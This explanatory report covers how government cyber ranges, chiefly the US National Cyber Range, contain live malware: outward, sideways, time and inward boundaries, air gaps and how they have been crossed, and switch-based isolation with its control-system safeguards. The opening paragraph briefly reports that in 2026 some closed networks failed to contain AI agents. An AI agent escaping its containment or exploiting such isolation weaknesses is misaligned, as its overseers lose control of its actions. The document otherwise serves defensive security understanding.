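# Containing Live Malicious Code on Government Cyber Ranges

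## What is a government cyber range, and why run live malicious code on one?

A cyber range is a network built for testing or training, where people can run attacks without affecting working systems. Armed forces and national agencies use ranges to learn how their computers, weapons and staff hold up under attack, and to try out their own attack tools. *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compares them with missile and firing ranges, where crews can use a weapon under controlled conditions and measure what it does. Developers of AI agents (AI models that use tools such as a command line to pursue a goal over many steps) need closed networks for much the same reason, and in 2026 some of those networks failed to contain the agents.

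Hwang and Bush place the cyber range between experiments on the real network, which are perfectly realistic but hard to control, and computer simulations, which testers can repeat at will but which may leave out something important. On a range, real operating systems and programs run inside a replica of a network, and staff can measure the replica, reset it and run the test again. The replica often includes an imitation internet. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards agency, lists web pages, browsers and email among the services a range can copy.

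Much of the equipment is virtual. A virtual machine is a complete computer imitated in software, and one physical server can host many of them. *National Cyber Range Overview* (Ferguson, Tall and Olsen, 2014) describes a mixture of virtual machines and physical hardware with artificial traffic running between them, and calls realism in an isolated environment "a special challenge". Realism and isolation conflict because a real military network has many outside connections and a safe test network should have very few.

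### Live malware and imitations of it

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer against its owner's wishes. Much of it relies on an exploit, a piece of code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers never allowed. Live malware is working malicious code. An imitation reproduces some of its behaviour without the harm, for example by sending the same pattern of traffic as an infected machine.

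Imitations of malware are often good enough, especially for training. *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 22,000-square-foot replica town in Huntsville, Alabama, with houses, a hospital and a data centre, where the FBI simulates ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. An agent learning to preserve evidence in a hospital probably gains little from facing live ransomware that could spread to other buildings.

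Imitated attacks, though, are limited by a trade-off that Hwang and Bush describe for test data in general. A recording of real traffic is highly realistic, but it plays the same way every time and cannot respond to a defender. A simulator can respond, but a good one is expensive and difficult to build because somebody has to understand the original well enough to model it.

New malware does not meet that last condition. *The National Cyber Range* (Christensen, 2015), a briefing by the director of the main US military range, advertised equipment that customers could reuse even after exposure to "the most malicious and sophisticated uncharacterized code". Uncharacterized code is code whose full behaviour nobody has yet worked out. An imitation could contain only the behaviour that analysts had already found, and the test is meant to find the rest.

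### The National Cyber Range

Christensen's range is the best-documented example. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed it between 2009 and 2012. Rosenstein and Corvese, who designed control software for a prototype led by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, write in *A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* (2012) that the range's aims included quick reconfiguration, large scale and simultaneous experiments at different security levels. In a later briefing, the National Cyber Range team (2017) marked four features as DARPA "hard problems": automation, the emulation of complex networks, and two containment features, Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) and sanitization. MILS lets separate environments at different classification levels share one facility without sharing data. Sanitization means returning exposed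 equipment to a known clean state or destroying it.

A classification level is a government's label for how much harm releasing a piece of information would do, and it determines who may see that information. The main US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence material, known as Sensitive Compartmented Information, requires approval in addition to a clearance.

Lockheed Martin won a $10.8 million contract to operate and beta-test the prototype, Defense Daily reported. According to *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (DARPA, 2012), military organizations ran seven large experiments on the range during a one-year beta phase. On October 1, 2012, responsibility passed to the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's test ranges. A budget justification, *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)* (Office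 of the Secretary of Defense, 2014), described the range at that point as a facility in Orlando, Florida, that could host four isolated events at once. The Defense Intelligence Agency had just accredited the range, formally accepting that it could operate at classification levels up to Top Secret with compartmented information. A typical event took a week to set up, a week or two to run and another week to analyse.

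Demand for the range grew quickly, from eight events in the first eleven months of fiscal year 2013 to more than fifty in fiscal year 2016. By March 2017, its team had counted 140 events in all. Those totals include events with no malicious code, such as tests of whether a system can handle its expected number of users, and they do not show how many events involved live malware.

An Army notice to contractors, reported in Intelligence Community News's *Army to hold National Cyber Range Complex Industry Day*, put the range's capacity at up to eight simultaneous events and described a plan for a connected group of similar facilities, now called the National Cyber Range Complex. Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Unveils New National Cyber Range to Bolster Defense Cybersecurity* lists four sites with a common core design: Orlando for training the military's cyber forces, Charleston for ships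 and submarines, Eglin for the Air Force, and Patuxent River for aircraft. HigherGov's summary of the budget request, *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, shows Eglin still working towards initial operation in the plans for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The programme that funds the complex and other networked testing spent about $27 million in 2014 and requested $211 million for 2026.

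The Test Resource Management Center writes in *National Cyber Range Complex* that the complex is meant to make US systems more resilient and US offensive capabilities more effective.

### Why the range runs real code

The first of Christensen's four reasons for using a cyber range was that some tests, such as "releasing self-propagating malware", could have catastrophic consequences on a working network. Such malware, commonly called a worm, spreads on its own. Each infected machine looks for others with the same weakness and copies the worm to them. Testers who want to know how fast a worm would move through a headquarters network, or whether a new defence would stop it, have to let it spread, and on a working network they would have no dependable way to bring it back under control.

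His other reasons concern what a tester can learn. Some techniques need a whole isolated network to move around in, including a stand-in for the internet. A test may need friendly, enemy and neutral networks at several security levels, which few organizations have to spare. Testers may also want to reset everything and repeat an attack with one condition changed, perhaps hundreds of times. That is impractical on a network other people are using, and with live malware, testers must also remove every trace of one run before starting the next.

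Customers' tests on the range in 2013 covered the spread of malware, among other subjects, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which described the range as a place to unleash "extremely malicious threats" on realistic copies of military systems. The purpose was to trace the damage from the network to the weapons connected to it, and from there to the mission. The Charleston site still offers malware analysis, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Hudgins and Norman (2023), in *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC) 101*, sum up the attraction as "unconstrained but nondestructive cyber activities".

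In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of a report on fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's operational testers (DOT&E) called for ranges that can generate malicious as well as neutral traffic, and for more investment in networks that resemble real targets. Realistic networks matter for testing attack tools, because a test on an unrealistic target reveals little about what a tool would do in use.

### Four boundaries

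On a cyber range, "nondestructive" means that any damage is contained. The basic unit of a range is the test enclave, the set of machines and links assigned to one event and isolated from everything else. Code or data can leave an enclave in four directions.

The outward boundary separates the range from the internet and from working military networks, and it extends well beyond the building. Staff at the Eglin site can bring remote people, equipment and facilities into an event over secure networks, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site*, and the range's team wrote in 2017 that connectivity "makes range location irrelevant". Malicious code could also escape through any of these links. Hudgins and Norman note that the network joining the cyber ranges uses links specific to each event, whereas a sister network for Secret-level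 testing stays permanently connected.

The sideways boundary lies between enclaves that are running at the same moment on shared infrastructure, possibly at different classification levels.

A range also has to keep successive tests separate. When an event ends, its servers return to a common pool, and the next customer's event may use them. Malware that survives the cleaning can pass from one test to the next even if the two never ran at the same time. Firmware, the low-level software stored in a device's own chips, makes this harder to rule out because it can survive a disk erasure. Old data can also leak from storage. *Lockheed Martin continues work on National Cyber Range training for virulent code* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2018) lists spills between archived tests among the things the range guards against.

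The inward boundary protects the range control system, the software and staff consoles that build, connect, monitor and dismantle the enclaves. Rosenstein and Corvese assumed in their design that attackers had already taken over every enclave and might send hostile commands to the control system or flood it with requests. They put cross-domain guards, devices that pass only specified kinds of data, between the enclaves and the control system. An attacker who got through could change the boundaries around everyone else's test, so a failure of the inward boundary can lead to failures in the other three directions. The design was for the Johns Hopkins prototype and does not describe the Orlando range, but any range that builds its enclaves automatically has a control system to protect.

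Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the range's actual containment works. Most public accounts of the range come from officials describing it to possible customers. Christensen mentioned independent validation of its capabilities but did not name the validators or give their findings.

### Two dangers

Both malicious code and secrets can get out at every boundary. The range's own staff recognized both dangers in their 2017 list of reasons to use a range, which included the risks of damaging connected systems, disrupting military operations, and exposing sensitive vulnerabilities, tactics and capabilities.

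| Boundary | Code getting out | Secrets getting out |
|---|---|---|
| Outward, to the internet and working networks | A worm reaches machines that nobody meant to attack | Test results or the design of a tool reach outsiders |
| Sideways, to other tests | Malware infects a neighbouring test or spoils its results | Staff on a Secret test see Top Secret data |
| Forward in time, to the next event | An infection survives in firmware | The next customer recovers leftover files |
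| Inward, to the range control system | Malware sends commands to the software that builds the walls | An insider at a console joins two enclaves, and data flows between them |

The insider in the last row, who would need no malware to cause a leak, comes from Rosenstein and Corvese. They conceded that staff with enough access could cause a data leak and then alter the logs that would have revealed it.

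A measure that keeps secret data from leaking may not stop malware from spreading, and the reverse is also true. A one-way link from a Secret enclave to a Top Secret one prevents Top Secret data from leaving through it, but a worm in the Secret enclave could still cross into the Top Secret one. Encryption between two sites keeps eavesdroppers from reading the traffic but doesn't block malware sent over the link. Cleaning methods have similar gaps. Overwriting a disk destroys the files on it but doesn't remove malware from firmware. Restoring a virtual machine from a clean copy removes the malware that was running on it, but fragments of secret files may remain on the underlying storage.

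The two dangers coincide when the code is secret. Someone who finds an escaped military attack tool can take it apart, learn which flaw it exploits and perhaps reuse it. But secrets can also leak while the tool stays inside its enclave. Christensen pointed out that cyber weapons are often classified at a higher level than the rest of the exercise. Trainees with lower clearances then watch the weapon take effect on their own screens, and a skilled observer might learn a good deal from that. Blocking network traffic doesn't prevent this, so the organizers have to control who is in the room and what they can see. The Eglin site has segregated event rooms inside its secure facility for its most restricted programmes.

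## How is a range cut off from the internet?

Operators have four main ways to restrict or remove a range's outside connections. From weakest to strongest, they are a firewall that allows only approved destinations, an encrypted private network between sites, a one-way data link, and an air gap. Systems on either side of an air gap share no network connection, so people have to carry data between them.

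### Four degrees of separation

A firewall sits between two networks and blocks any traffic that its rules do not allow. Hudgins and Norman describe a strict version on the Secret-level network of JMETC, the Pentagon programme that links test sites. Before a test involving an outside network, staff draw up a schedule of the participating laboratories, their network addresses and the kinds of traffic they will exchange. The firewall passes only traffic that matches the schedule.

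A list of approved addresses would stop a worm that tried addresses at random. But malware that has taken over a scheduled machine can send traffic from an approved address to an approved destination, and the list will let it through. It can then try to reach whatever the destination is connected to. According to the Test Resource Management Center's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability* (2024), the Secret-level test network links to sites on SIPRNet, the military's working network for Secret information. Arnwine (2015), in *Developing the Infrastructure and Methodologies for Cyber Security T&E*, listed cyber testing as a use this network did not support. JMETC has a separate network for cyber testing.

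An encrypted private network connects distant sites while keeping their traffic separate from the network in between. In this technique, called tunnelling, a gateway at the first site encrypts each packet of data, including its address, and places it inside a new packet addressed to a gateway at the second site, which unwraps it. On the network in between, only the gateways' addresses and the encrypted data are visible. As long as the gateways send and accept nothing outside the tunnel, malware in the test cannot reach machines on that network, even though its traffic runs over the same cables. This condition is easy to break, because many office systems let a laptop use a tunnel and the ordinary internet at the same time. A range gateway must not allow this. The tunnel also does not protect the site at the other end.

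A one-way data link, or data diode, commonly uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can come back. *Cyber Capability Development Centre (CCDC) Science & Technology (S&T) Requirements, Logical Architecture* (Magar, 2013), a design for a Canadian defence laboratory, specifies a diode that lets data into the classified side but not out.

The protection depends on which way the diode points. If it points into the range, staff can send in updates and malware samples while code and secrets stay inside, although unwanted malware can also come in. If it points outward, measurements can leave and nobody outside can send the malware commands, but the malware can leave too. Either way, ordinary web browsing and most file transfers stop working because they need replies. The receiver cannot report that part of a file is missing, so senders often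 transmit everything more than once.

An air gap removes the range's connection to the internet, so a worm cannot spread across the gap through the network and nobody outside can control the malware. But an active wireless chip restores the connection, and a maintenance laptop that joins the range and later an office network can carry an infection between them. Updates, samples and results still have to cross the gap, usually on discs or USB drives.

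### The networks that join US ranges

A strict air gap would confine each test to one site, but many US military tests need several. The laboratory that houses a warship's combat system cannot be moved to the National Cyber Range in Orlando, Florida, and the military has too few red teams, the specialists who play the attacker, to send them to every site. *Distributed Cyber T&E* (Ferguson, 2014) describes an evaluation of an offensive capability in which the test environment was split between a unit in Texas and the Orlando range.

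Two closed networks make such tests possible. One is the Joint Information Operations Range (JIOR), which is mainly a set of connections. An early Joint Staff budget document describes it as existing ranges, laboratories and information warfare centres joined by a persistent secure link. The Joint Staff's *Support to Information Operations Capability* (2015) calls it a "closed-loop" network, meaning that traffic is meant to begin and end at member sites, and says it uses encrypted tunnels over existing networks.

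JIOR has grown steadily. The Joint Staff reported adding sites and capacity in fiscal year 2014 to support a 50 percent rise in demand. When the Naval Postgraduate School in California joined, *NPS Gains Access to Joint Information Operations Range* (Norket, 2021) described the network as "globally-distributed".

The other is the JMETC MILS Network, which carries cyber tests and tests classified above Secret. Arnwine describes two layers of encryption. If a machine in Florida sends data to one in Maryland during a Secret event, for example, the data first enters that event's encrypted tunnel. A second encryptor, of a type the National Security Agency approves for classified information, then adds the outer layer of encryption to everything leaving the site and sends it over the unclassified Defense Research and Engineering Network. Equipment in Maryland removes the outer layer, then the inner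 one, and delivers the data to the event's machines. A Top Secret event can run between the same two buildings at the same time in a different inner tunnel.

Each event on the network needs a security agreement, which lasts up to a year. The network had nine working sites in October 2015 and now connects the facilities of the National Cyber Range Complex, according to the Test Resource Management Center.

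Neither JIOR nor the MILS Network is air-gapped from the networks that carry its traffic. Their separation depends on encryption and on how staff have configured the gateways. Encryption does not stop malware from travelling between sites, so every added site enlarges the area to be contained. If a worm can move freely through an event that spans six sites, all six need an intact outward boundary. Each site has its own office network, removable drives and maintenance staff, and one forgotten connection at any site could let the worm out.

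Six is a realistic number, since Ferguson lists six participants, in Alabama and Virginia, in the missile-defence event that first connected JMETC's network to JIOR. A Navy red team used the combined network for penetration testing, in which friendly attackers look for ways into a system. In the same briefing, Ferguson describes a Pentagon training range that users could join either through JIOR or through an encrypted connection over the public internet. Ferguson does not suggest that any event used both routes at once, but someone has to make sure that none does.

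According to an archived official page, *National Cyber Range*, customers could attach their own systems as "black boxes" without the range having to renew its security approval. This helps customers with secret or unusual devices, but it makes containment depend partly on hardware whose insides the range's staff may not have examined.

One way to limit the danger is to connect the sites but keep the malware at one of them. In a scenario Ferguson describes, the attack runs only inside the National Cyber Range because the malware is too dangerous to share. A white cell, the group that referees an exercise, decides what the attack would have done to the system under test at another site, and only that effect travels over the network. If the malware disables a server at the range in Orlando, for example, the referees might cut off the data that a radar display elsewhere would have received from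 it. The radar crew then has to cope with the loss, though no malicious code has left Florida. Because the radar is never exposed to the malware, the test cannot uncover a weakness in the radar that the referees did not expect.

### An internet inside the range

Much malware relies on the internet. It may look up addresses, contact its operators for instructions and download further components, and it may do very little if nothing responds. A range therefore has to imitate the internet. The Joint Staff lists internet traffic among the things JIOR replicates, and Christensen mentions interactive websites as a feature of the National Cyber Range.

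The imitation of the internet depends on controlling how machines find one another. On the real internet, the domain name system translates a website's name into a numerical address. A range can run its own version, so that a request for a well-known news site leads to a server in the same test enclave, which returns a copy of the page. Other programs simulate ordinary users, whose browsing and email create background traffic that can conceal the attack. When malware tries to contact its operators, it reaches a server controlled by the testers, which can send whatever instructions they want to study.

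If a sample tries to download a second component that analysts have never obtained, the imitation internet cannot supply it. Magar records that researchers at Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre in Quebec, wanted a direct, unfiltered internet connection so that malware could "call home" or fetch its missing parts. Some experiments are allowed real outside connections under separate rules.

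An imitation internet can also make a containment failure worse. For realism, its builders may give the copied websites the same IP addresses as the originals. This is harmless while the range is sealed, but if somebody connects the enclave to an outside network by mistake, an attack on an imitation bank may reach the real one, because the packets already carry its address. Testers can instead use addresses reserved for private networks, which the public internet does not normally route, but malware or an attentive trainee may notice the difference.

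### Canada's separate domains

Magar, a contractor, combined several of these measures in a design for a shared cyber laboratory that Defence Research and Development Canada wanted. Magar based the design on about 120 requirements collected from the agency's researchers. The document is a proposal, and the agency may have built something different.

The laboratory would have two main domains. Researchers could use the Unclassified Domain from their offices and eventually over the internet. The Classified Domain, for work up to the Secret level, would occupy a separate physical space, and researchers could reach it only from inside the laboratory.

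Routine maintenance required a link between the Unclassified Domain and the Classified Domain, because even computers meant to be isolated need software updates, which come from the internet. Staff would download the updates in a tightly controlled zone of the Unclassified Domain and send them to the Classified Domain through a diode. A filter would look for harmful content in the files and remove it where possible. Magar expected that some data would need to go the other way, and a person would have to review it first.

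Special enclaves would house experiments that suited neither domain. One would be a version of DETER, a testbed designed for repeatable experiments with malicious code. It would have firewalls and no route for packets to leave, and physically separate links would keep its experiments from interfering with one another. Researchers in the main laboratory could still start and monitor all but the most dangerous experiments. For "particularly virulent code", Magar proposed a completely isolated laboratory whose disk drives and memory chips would never leave or be used for another purpose.

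The two domains separate work by secrecy, which is a poor guide to how dangerous code is. The Classified Domain had the stronger boundary, but the Valcartier researchers planned to analyse malware in an unclassified domain with an internet connection, since criminal malware is rarely classified. Without the enclaves, live samples would have been in the part of the laboratory with the most outside contact. The enclaves prevent this only if staff recognize which samples need one before running them.

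### One sample in, one log out

Suppose analysts have captured a new worm and want to see how it spreads through a copy of a headquarters network in an air-gapped enclave. The following sequence combines parts of Magar's design with common practice in malware analysis.

The sample starts in a repository on the analysts' network. Magar notes that laboratories typically store malware in encrypted archives with a common password. Everyone knows the password, so it won't stop a thief, but it keeps people from running the file by accident and antivirus software from deleting it. An analyst calculates the archive's hash, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes. A second person approves that exact file for the event, and the analyst copies it to a blank write-once disc.

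The normal check on incoming files is useless here because it blocks malicious code, which is what the analysts want to bring in. Instead, staff inside the enclave confirm that the disc holds only one file and that its hash matches the approved hash. This shows that the right worm has arrived and that nobody has altered it or added anything on the way. The disc then stays inside the enclave.

Before unpacking the archive, staff send harmless traffic from several machines towards outside addresses and check that none gets out. Then they release the worm. Recording equipment copies the traffic through taps that can receive but not transmit, so the worm can't easily use the recorder to reach other machines.

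Taking the results out is harder, because they come from a network that the worm controlled. A full recording of the traffic probably contains a working copy of the worm, because the infected machines were sending it to one another. Documents and spreadsheets can also hide malicious code. The analysts therefore reduce the recording to plain text with four columns: the time, the sending machine, the receiving machine, and whether the infection succeeded. A program rejects any line that does not fit this format.

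This rigid format would also suit a cross-domain guard, which officials must approve before it is used between classified networks. In the US Army War College paper *Solving the Cross-Domain Conundrum*, Koelsch (2013) points out that even a flawless guard is of little use unless the systems on both sides share data standards.

Next, a reviewer reads the log for secrets, such as the name of the headquarters. People are good at spotting a stray name but would probably miss a message hidden in the last digits of the timestamps, so the analysts round the times to the nearest second. Staff copy the approved log to a new disc, and the recipient opens it first on an isolated machine. The log shows how fast the worm spread, but an analyst outside the enclave who wants to know how it chose its targets has to go in and look at the full recording.

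### How air gaps have been crossed

Malware has crossed this kind of separation on removable drives before. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz infected US military networks. According to "Defending a New Domain", a 2010 *Foreign Affairs* article by William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, the infection began when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. It could bypass the barriers between networks by copying itself to a removable drive that someone then plugged in elsewhere. The Pentagon temporarily banned removable drives in response.

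Other attackers have built malware specifically to target physically isolated networks. In 2021, the security company ESET studied all 17 sets of such tools known at the time, according to Williams (2021), in *ESET analyses malicious frameworks targeting physically isolated networks*. SecurityWeek reported that all 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows computers, and that four had emerged in 2020.

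*Jumping the air gap*, a 2022 talk by Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, explains that their earlier study counted only malware that sets up covert, offline communication between an isolated system and the attacker. In a typical case, the attacker infects an internet-connected computer whose user also works on the isolated network. The malware hides on the user's USB drive, runs on the isolated machine, and copies files from it to the drive. The user then unknowingly carries the files back to the first computer, where the malware sends them to the attacker.

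Seventeen tools in 15 years is a small number, but it is a poor measure of how often air gaps fail. It includes only tools that somebody discovered, on networks whose owners had reason to look. It also leaves out malware that crosses a gap without sending anything back, which is the more relevant kind for a range. Malware on a range starts inside, so it doesn't have to get in, find something and bring it out, as a spying tool does. Any worm that copies itself to removable drives could escape on the one used to carry out the test results.

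TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes more recent cases, in which a group called GoldenJackal reportedly also used USB drives to steal information from isolated European government systems on at least three occasions. Researchers have shown in laboratories that isolated computers can also leak data through sound or radio emissions, but the known attackers have used USB drives, which are easier.

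Dorais-Joncas, commenting for ESET, called air gapping "not a silver bullet" and blamed outdated systems and poor employee habits for much of the remaining risk. Some of those habits are a response to the separation. Koelsch, writing about military staff who work across several classified networks, said that in many cases commanders break the rules when approved transfers are too slow or unavailable. Range staff with a deadline and a slow review process face a similar temptation. A stricter boundary can therefore be less safe if it makes routine work so difficult that people find ways around it.

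An air gap prevents data from crossing by network as long as no connection exists, but it does not control what people carry. A range can also adopt the rule from Magar's isolated malware laboratory that storage taken in never comes out. Researchers would then have to take their findings out in some other form, such as handwritten notes, which cannot infect a computer but can still reveal a secret.

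## How are simultaneous tests kept apart from each other?

An air gap around a range does not separate two tests running inside it. Operators can avoid this problem by running one test at a time. In 2009, DARPA described existing ranges as working this way, with a single security level and everything protected at "system-high", which means treating the whole range as if it were as secret as the most secret thing on it. Everyone who uses such a range needs clearance for the top level, even for an unclassified test, and other customers wait while staff set up and take down the current test. DARPA's answer was Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS), with a separate environment for each test.

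### From four events to eight

Multilevel security, the older alternative to MILS, puts Secret and Top Secret data on one system and relies on that system to control who can see each item. Every program that handles both kinds of data must therefore work correctly. Under MILS, the programs in a Secret event never handle Top Secret data, so a fault in them can't reveal any. Engineers still have to trust the mechanism that separates the environments, but it is much smaller and easier to check.

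In October 2015, Christensen reported that the National Cyber Range could run up to four events at once, at levels up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. For each event, software chose machines from a common pool, connected them in the required layout and installed the programs. A server could therefore host a Top Secret event and, after cleaning, an unclassified one. The building had only two test rooms and was described as having space for at least two independent events, so when four ran at once, some customers probably took part remotely.

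The range still had four independent test beds in October 2016, according to *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2016). It had stopped running events that August for a security reassessment and new hardware. By March 2017, the National Cyber Range team reported twice as many test beds, five times the computing equipment and three times the storage capacity. The doubling fits the figure of eight simultaneous events in the Army's notice to contractors. A draft contract from the same month, the U.S. Army's *Performance Work Statement (PWS) for National Cyber Range Complex (NCRC)* (2017), set the same figure for each site in the planned complex.

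The latest public figure for simultaneous events seems to be eight, and it is nine years old. Ward (2021), in *National Cyber Ranges*, described a security architecture at the Charleston site that lets planners run events for different customers at the same time, but gave no total. The official pages for the complex and its Eglin site don't give one either, nor does NAVAIR's *National Cyber Range Complex Patuxent River*.

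Doubling the number of events more than doubles the work of separating them, because every pair must be kept isolated from each other. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* events, so four events have 6 pairs and eight have 28. With eight events, a mistake in changing one could connect it to any of the other seven.

Most details of how the Orlando range keeps those pairs apart are not public. Christensen mentions an "encapsulation architecture", and an archived official page refers to "state-of-the-art network isolation capabilities". The best-documented design is for a range that DARPA did not choose.

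### Two prototypes

DARPA paid two teams to build competing prototypes, starting in January 2010. Lockheed Martin received $30.8 million, according to *Virtual firing range in cyberspace* (2011), a Reuters report in Dawn. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Receives $24.7 Million to Build Prototype Cyber Range* reports the other team's award and names Secure Decisions, a division of Applied Visions, among the laboratory's partners. Secure Decisions, where Rosenstein and Corvese worked, built the range control system for the Johns Hopkins prototype between January 2010 and April 2011.

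That September, DARPA gave the next contract to Lockheed Martin, making it the project's only contractor, Defense Daily reported. The award notice, SAM Daily's *National Cyber Range Phase II-B* (2011), describes the work as a continuation of Lockheed's earlier phases. The system that Rosenstein and Corvese described is therefore a rival to the one that went into service in Orlando, and no public evidence shows that Orlando adopted any of it. Both teams faced the same problems because they shared DARPA's goals, but they may have solved them differently.

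According to the award notice, Lockheed's tasks also included correcting the winning prototype's remaining deficiencies from independent verification and validation, in which outside reviewers check that a system meets its requirements. It is unclear from the notice whether any of the deficiencies concerned isolation. The design has probably changed since then. A later task order, summarized in HigherGov's *W900KK21D0007-W900KK24F0012*, includes modernizing the complex and designing and building network architecture for its sites.

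### A switch that behaves like a cable

The Johns Hopkins prototype separated its tests with a layer-1 switch. Layer 1 is the lowest layer of a network, the physical signal in the wire or fibre. A layer-1 switch joins one port to another as a cable would, passing the signal along without reading any of the traffic. An ordinary office switch works at layer 2 and uses the destination address on each unit of traffic to determine where to send it.

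The switch does the job of a technician moving cables on a panel, but on command and much faster. If it has not connected two enclaves, malware in one cannot reach the other through the switch, whatever addresses it puts on its packets. The switch also has no address table for malware to corrupt.

The weak point is the software that makes and breaks connections between enclaves, since anyone who controls it can join two of them. The range needed this ability because DARPA wanted a collection of test beds that could run separately or combine into larger ones, according to Dawn. Most of the design that Rosenstein and Corvese describe is therefore about controlling who can send commands to the switch.

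The range control system recorded whether each set of machines was available, assigned or resetting, and whether each enclave was being built, running, being dismantled or failed. It also recorded which machines belonged to which enclave, how the switch connected them, and whether they had power. This record had to be accurate at every moment, including halfway through a change and after a crash, because whether a new connection was safe depended on the existing ones.

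Each enclave had its own cross-domain guard between it and the control system, so malware that took over one guard would not automatically gain a path into another enclave, as it might if the enclaves shared a guard.

The designers also limited contact between the control system and the tests as much as they could. A separate controller inside each enclave ran the experiment. The designers accepted that malware could attack this controller because the controller had no authority over the rest of the range and disappeared with its enclave.

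### Four parts, none able to act alone

Rosenstein and Corvese divided the range control system into four subcomponents:

- The Client gives staff their screens and lets them request work.
- The Range Controller receives requests from staff and from the enclaves, and applies the range's operating rules.
- The Transaction System checks any request that would alter the range and turns it into a plan.
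- The Action Processor checks the plan and carries it out. It alone can change a machine's assignment, connections or power.

No subcomponent could initiate, plan and execute a change by itself. An attacker who took over the Range Controller could ask to join two enclaves, but the Transaction System would still have to plan the change and the Action Processor would have to run that plan with its checks. The designers also made most of the parts self-contained, so that an error or break-in at one would not spread to the others.

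The parts that could do the most damage had the strongest protection. The designers grouped the Transaction System and the Action Processor as the Switch Controller, for which isolation came first and "all else was secondary". The Switch Controller sat behind more physical and digital barriers than the Client, which staff could reach fairly easily.

### Adding one machine to a running test

Suppose a team is watching a worm spread through a copy of a headquarters network in enclave A and wants to add a file server to see whether the worm attacks it. The team's controller inside the enclave sends a request specifying the task and the kind of machine required. The guard checks that the request is of a permitted type and passes it on.

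The Range Controller checks the request against its rules, which might cover whether the team has booked another server and whether one is free. The request then goes to the Transaction System because it would alter the range.

The Transaction System holds a fixed template for each task it can perform. It fills in the details, in this case enclave A and the chosen server, and produces an ordered list of small steps called actions. The list contains every security and isolation check as well as the work itself. For this task it might look like this:

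1. Confirm that enclave A is running.
2. Confirm that the server is clean and that no other enclave is using it.
3. Confirm that the server has no connections.
4. Record the server as belonging to enclave A.
5. Tell the switch to connect the server to enclave A.
6. Confirm that no path leads from enclave A to any other enclave.
7. Turn on the server's power.

The Action Processor runs the listed actions one at a time, in order. In this version the server stays off until the last check succeeds, so a mistake in the wiring can't expose a running machine.

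The Action Processor can also make other transactions wait until it finishes the current one. Otherwise, if enclaves A and B requested the same server at the same moment, the software could check both requests before acting on either. Both checks would find the server free, and the resulting connections could join the two enclaves through it.

Breaking each task into small, independent actions made the code easier to review, because an inspector could examine them one at a time. It also produced a log as a by-product. If the control system crashed after step 5, the log would show that the server was connected but nobody had yet confirmed the enclave's isolation.

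Suppose the worm has taken over the controller in enclave A and requests a server that belongs to enclave B. The guard may let the request through, because its form is correct. The Transaction System then fails to build a plan, because giving that server to enclave A would violate isolation. The worm also cannot request a direct connection between two ports, because the Transaction System accepts requests only for whole tasks and has no template for such a connection.

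Fixed templates make the range less flexible. If a customer needs a change that no template covers, engineers have to write a new template, and someone should review it before it runs on a range that holds other people's secrets.

### Threats, defences and an admitted weakness

Rosenstein and Corvese list four kinds of threat, of which hostile activity from the enclaves shaped the design most. Assuming that attackers already control every enclave is sensible on a range, where customers release malicious code on purpose. It also means the isolation doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a machine is infected. The guards, the Range Controller's position in front of the Switch Controller, and the built-in checks all protect against malicious commands.

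A compromised enclave could also flood the control system with requests. The guards discard malformed requests, and the Transaction System rejects well-formed ones with unacceptable details. Large numbers of valid requests are harder to handle because each one looks legitimate. The Action Processor could first serve enclaves that send fewer requests, and the Range Controller could refuse requests beyond a certain number. A normal test that needed many changes quickly would presumably face the same delays.

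Such delays could, in principle, also carry information. If heavy use by a Top Secret enclave slows responses to a Secret one, malware in the first could signal to malware in the second by alternating between busy and quiet periods. The channel would be very slow, and the attacker would need code in both enclaves. But the signal would pass through a control system that was working as intended, and the system's records would show no connection between the enclaves.

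Faulty or malicious hardware was another threat, because it could fail in unpredictable ways and report little or nothing. If a layer-1 switch reported a connection as broken while it was still carrying a signal, any check that relied on that report would miss the fault. The defences were to buy only from trusted vendors, develop tests with them, and test new hardware and firmware extensively before use. Staff could add a check that doesn't rely on the switch's reports, for example by sending a signal into one enclave and listening for it in the others.

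The remaining threat was the range's own staff. The designers tightly restricted access to the Switch Controller, and separate checks across the enclaves would detect an improper connection. They admitted, however, that an insider with enough access could still alter both the system and its logs. The division into four parts does not prevent this, because it limits only what each program can do, and such an insider could change the programs.

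Organizations commonly guard against insiders by requiring two people for every sensitive change and by copying log entries immediately to a machine that a different team controls, so that an insider needs an accomplice. They can also give engineers fewer reasons to open the sensitive system. The Army's draft contract for the National Cyber Range Complex told contractors to troubleshoot in a separate unclassified environment, with unclassified data, unless they could not recreate the problem there. It also required a board, chaired by the chief engineer, to approve changes to each site's architecture. These rules should catch many careless changes, but an insider with direct access could ignore them.

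DARPA did not put the Johns Hopkins prototype into service, so there is no operating record of how well it isolates tests. The argument that its isolation would hold rests on the design alone, and it is fairly strong for malware but weaker for trusted staff.

### Physical and virtual separation

Software has to do some of the separating, because a layer-1 switch separates only whole physical machines, and a large test needs more of them than any range could afford to buy. The National Cyber Range advertised networks of up to 40,000 nodes, most of which must have been virtual. Even large layer-1 switches usually have only a few hundred ports.

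Virtual networks divide one physical network into several. The switch labels each unit of traffic with the number of its virtual network and delivers it only to ports that belong to that network. Traffic from different tests can share a switch and cables, with only the labels keeping it apart. One port set to accept every label can undo the separation.

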